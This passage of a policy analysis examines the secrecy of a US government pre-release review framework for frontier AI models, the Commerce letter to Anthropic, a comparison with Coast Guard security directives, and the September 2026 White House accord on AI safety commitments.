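Critics with different politics think the freedom is mostly nominal. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". Their case rests on what happened in June, when Commerce showed that it could shut down a company's best products within hours, then restored them after the company made promises about its future models. Meanwhile OpenAI,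 which told the government who its early customers were, reached general release in two weeks. Developers know this when they decide whether to submit their next models.

Anthropic's cooperation with the government complicates their case. The company worked with officials for weeks before it launched Fable 5 and let them test the safeguards, but it still received the letter. So Commerce was not punishing a company for refusing to cooperate, and a developer that joins the framework cannot count on protection from a similar letter. The June events gave developers a reason to keep officials satisfied in general, and joining the framework is one way to do that.

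"Voluntary" is therefore legally accurate, but it is misleading about the choice a large developer of closed models faces. The word is accurate for small companies because many of them appear likely to be left out altogether.

The best evidence that developers can freely decline a review would be one that declined, released its model and heard nothing more from the government. This may already have happened, but outsiders can't know because nobody has to disclose who took part. The White House could publish the number of covered models whose developers declined, without naming them. A count that stayed at zero for years would not prove coercion, since every developer might have found the review useful, but a few refusals without consequences would largely answer the critics.

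### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The order requires secrecy about the benchmark, and there are good reasons for this. The tests presumably show which kinds of attack worry the government most, which a foreign intelligence service would like to know. Developers who knew the threshold or the test questions could also tune a model to score just below the threshold.

Keeping the benchmark from the public does little to prevent tuning, though, because the public doesn't train frontier models. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the companies that could tune a model may be among the few who learn the results. A developer could submit several versions of a model and learn roughly where the threshold is, even from yes-or-no answers. The NSA can reduce the risk by changing the tests and telling developers only whether a model counts as covered.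 Publishing the rest of the framework would not increase this risk.

The argument about customer lists is sound, but it justifies withholding only names, and perhaps the names of a few organizations whose defenses would attract attackers if people knew they had a powerful new tool. It does not justify withholding the criteria for choosing partners, or how many partners are banks, utilities or foreign governments. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

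Officials have also defended the secrecy on the grounds that the document is still evolving, according to Mitchell. But TSA has changed its pipeline directive almost every year since 2021 and has published each version since 2022. Readers can follow the revisions if each new edition has a date and a list of changes.

Despite these benefits, the secrecy leaves developers unsure whether the rules apply to them. Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody really understood what would put a model in the "penalty box". A startup raising money for a new model cannot tell investors whether to expect a delay of a month or more before launch. Semafor reported industry fears that companies that had not been briefed would stay out of the process because they knew too little about it. If they do, secrecy reduces the number of models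 the government examines.

Invited companies gain an advantage. Three of them suggested changes to a draft that their competitors have never seen, and can plan their launches around the final version. Smaller and open-source developers told Fortune (2026) that safety rules written this way could entrench the dominant firms. This could happen even if everyone acts in good faith, because officials who consult only large companies will hear mostly about what those companies find practical and little about what a team of 30 can afford.

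No one outside the review process checks it. Independent evaluators who studied the Hugging Face attack cannot find out whether the government tests for the same kind of failure, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap that each side assumes the other has filled. Protect Democracy adds that Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen. Critics of secret law make the same complaint about surveillance rules, but it has more force here because the government has published so little about how the review works. The Coast Guard, by contrast, announced its crane directives and gave its reasons for them.

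Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that is generally friendly to new technology, accepts that the benchmark may need to be classified. Of the rest, he told Mitchell: "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." The order supports this division, since it puts the tests and the procedure in separate paragraphs and classifies only the tests. A published version could contain these parts:

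- the definition of a covered model in ordinary words, and how to ask whether a model meets it
- the confidentiality and security conditions that apply while the government has the model
- the criteria for trusted partners, and how an organization can apply to become one
- the legal basis for the review
- the number of models reviewed each year, and how many of those reviews led to changes

The restricted part would contain the test questions, the threshold, the names of partners and anything the reviewers learn about an unreleased model. Some of this could become public after a specified event. For example, once a model is on general sale, the government could confirm that it reviewed the model and give the dates, as OpenAI has already done in part for Astra.

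Publishing the security conditions might help a thief a little by revealing how developers guard a model during the review. Most of that detail can go into the restricted part. Axios has already reported the general duty to keep access logs, which is ordinary practice.

### Comparison with the Coast Guard's procedure

The Coast Guard's crane directives are also restricted, but the agency must follow a published procedure to issue one. Much less published procedure applies to the letter to Anthropic and the review framework.

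| | Coast Guard directive | Commerce letter to Anthropic | Review framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Maritime security statutes and a published regulation | Export control statute and regulations, applied in a new way | An executive order; the government has named no statute |
| Public notice | A notice in the Federal Register | None; Anthropic announced it | The order is public; officials told reporters that the framework was complete |
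| Who is covered | A described group, such as owners of Chinese-made cranes | One company, two models and all their foreign users | Developers of closed models that meet undefined criteria |
| How to obtain the text | Ask the Captain of the Port and prove a need to know | Only the recipient gets it | By invitation; no published way to ask |
| Alternatives | Propose an equivalent measure | Apply for a license or negotiate | Decline to take part |
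| Appeal | Within the Coast Guard, then in court | No route in the letter's public description; a customer sued | None in the order |

The differences exist partly because the AI rules are called voluntary. The Coast Guard has to announce its directives, consider alternatives and hear appeals because people must obey them. A government that only invites companies to cooperate can argue that it owes them none of this. But if large developers cannot comfortably refuse, they have the burden of a rule without the usual protections.

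The Coast Guard's notice would be the easiest part to copy. One page in the Federal Register could announce that the framework exists, describe the developers it concerns and give an address for requesting a copy. If officials insist on secrecy, they could require requesters to sign a confidentiality agreement, as trade associations do before they receive SSI. A small developer would then know whom to ask and, if refused, would have a record of the refusal to challenge.

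Commerce could have used a public rule instead of a private letter. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features of a model worry them, they could add those features to a temporary category in the published export control list, so that every developer would face the same rule. This would take longer than a letter and would not suit a real emergency, but Commerce could have begun the work on June 13 and published the category when it was ready. Just Security argues that Commerce could end speculation about its motives toward Anthropic by issuing public guidance on the threat, how to remove it and whether other models might have similar weaknesses.

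### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

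It is not yet clear whether the public will be able to read those standards. There is less reason to restrict them than to restrict the review framework. Standards for internal controls would typically cover matters such as who can stop a release, how staff report a problem and what an auditor may inspect, and this information is almost useless to a criminal. Where a company's answers to the standards describe its defenses, they can stay confidential, as a port's security plan does under the Coast Guard's public cybersecurity rule.

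Publishing the minimum standards would also do more good than publishing a test threshold. Smaller companies could adopt the standards without an invitation, and California and New York could compare them with their own laws' requirements. Customers and investors would need the standards to understand the audits. If an auditor reports in 2027 that a company met the standards, and only the six companies and the government have read them, other readers of the report will not know what the company had to do to pass.
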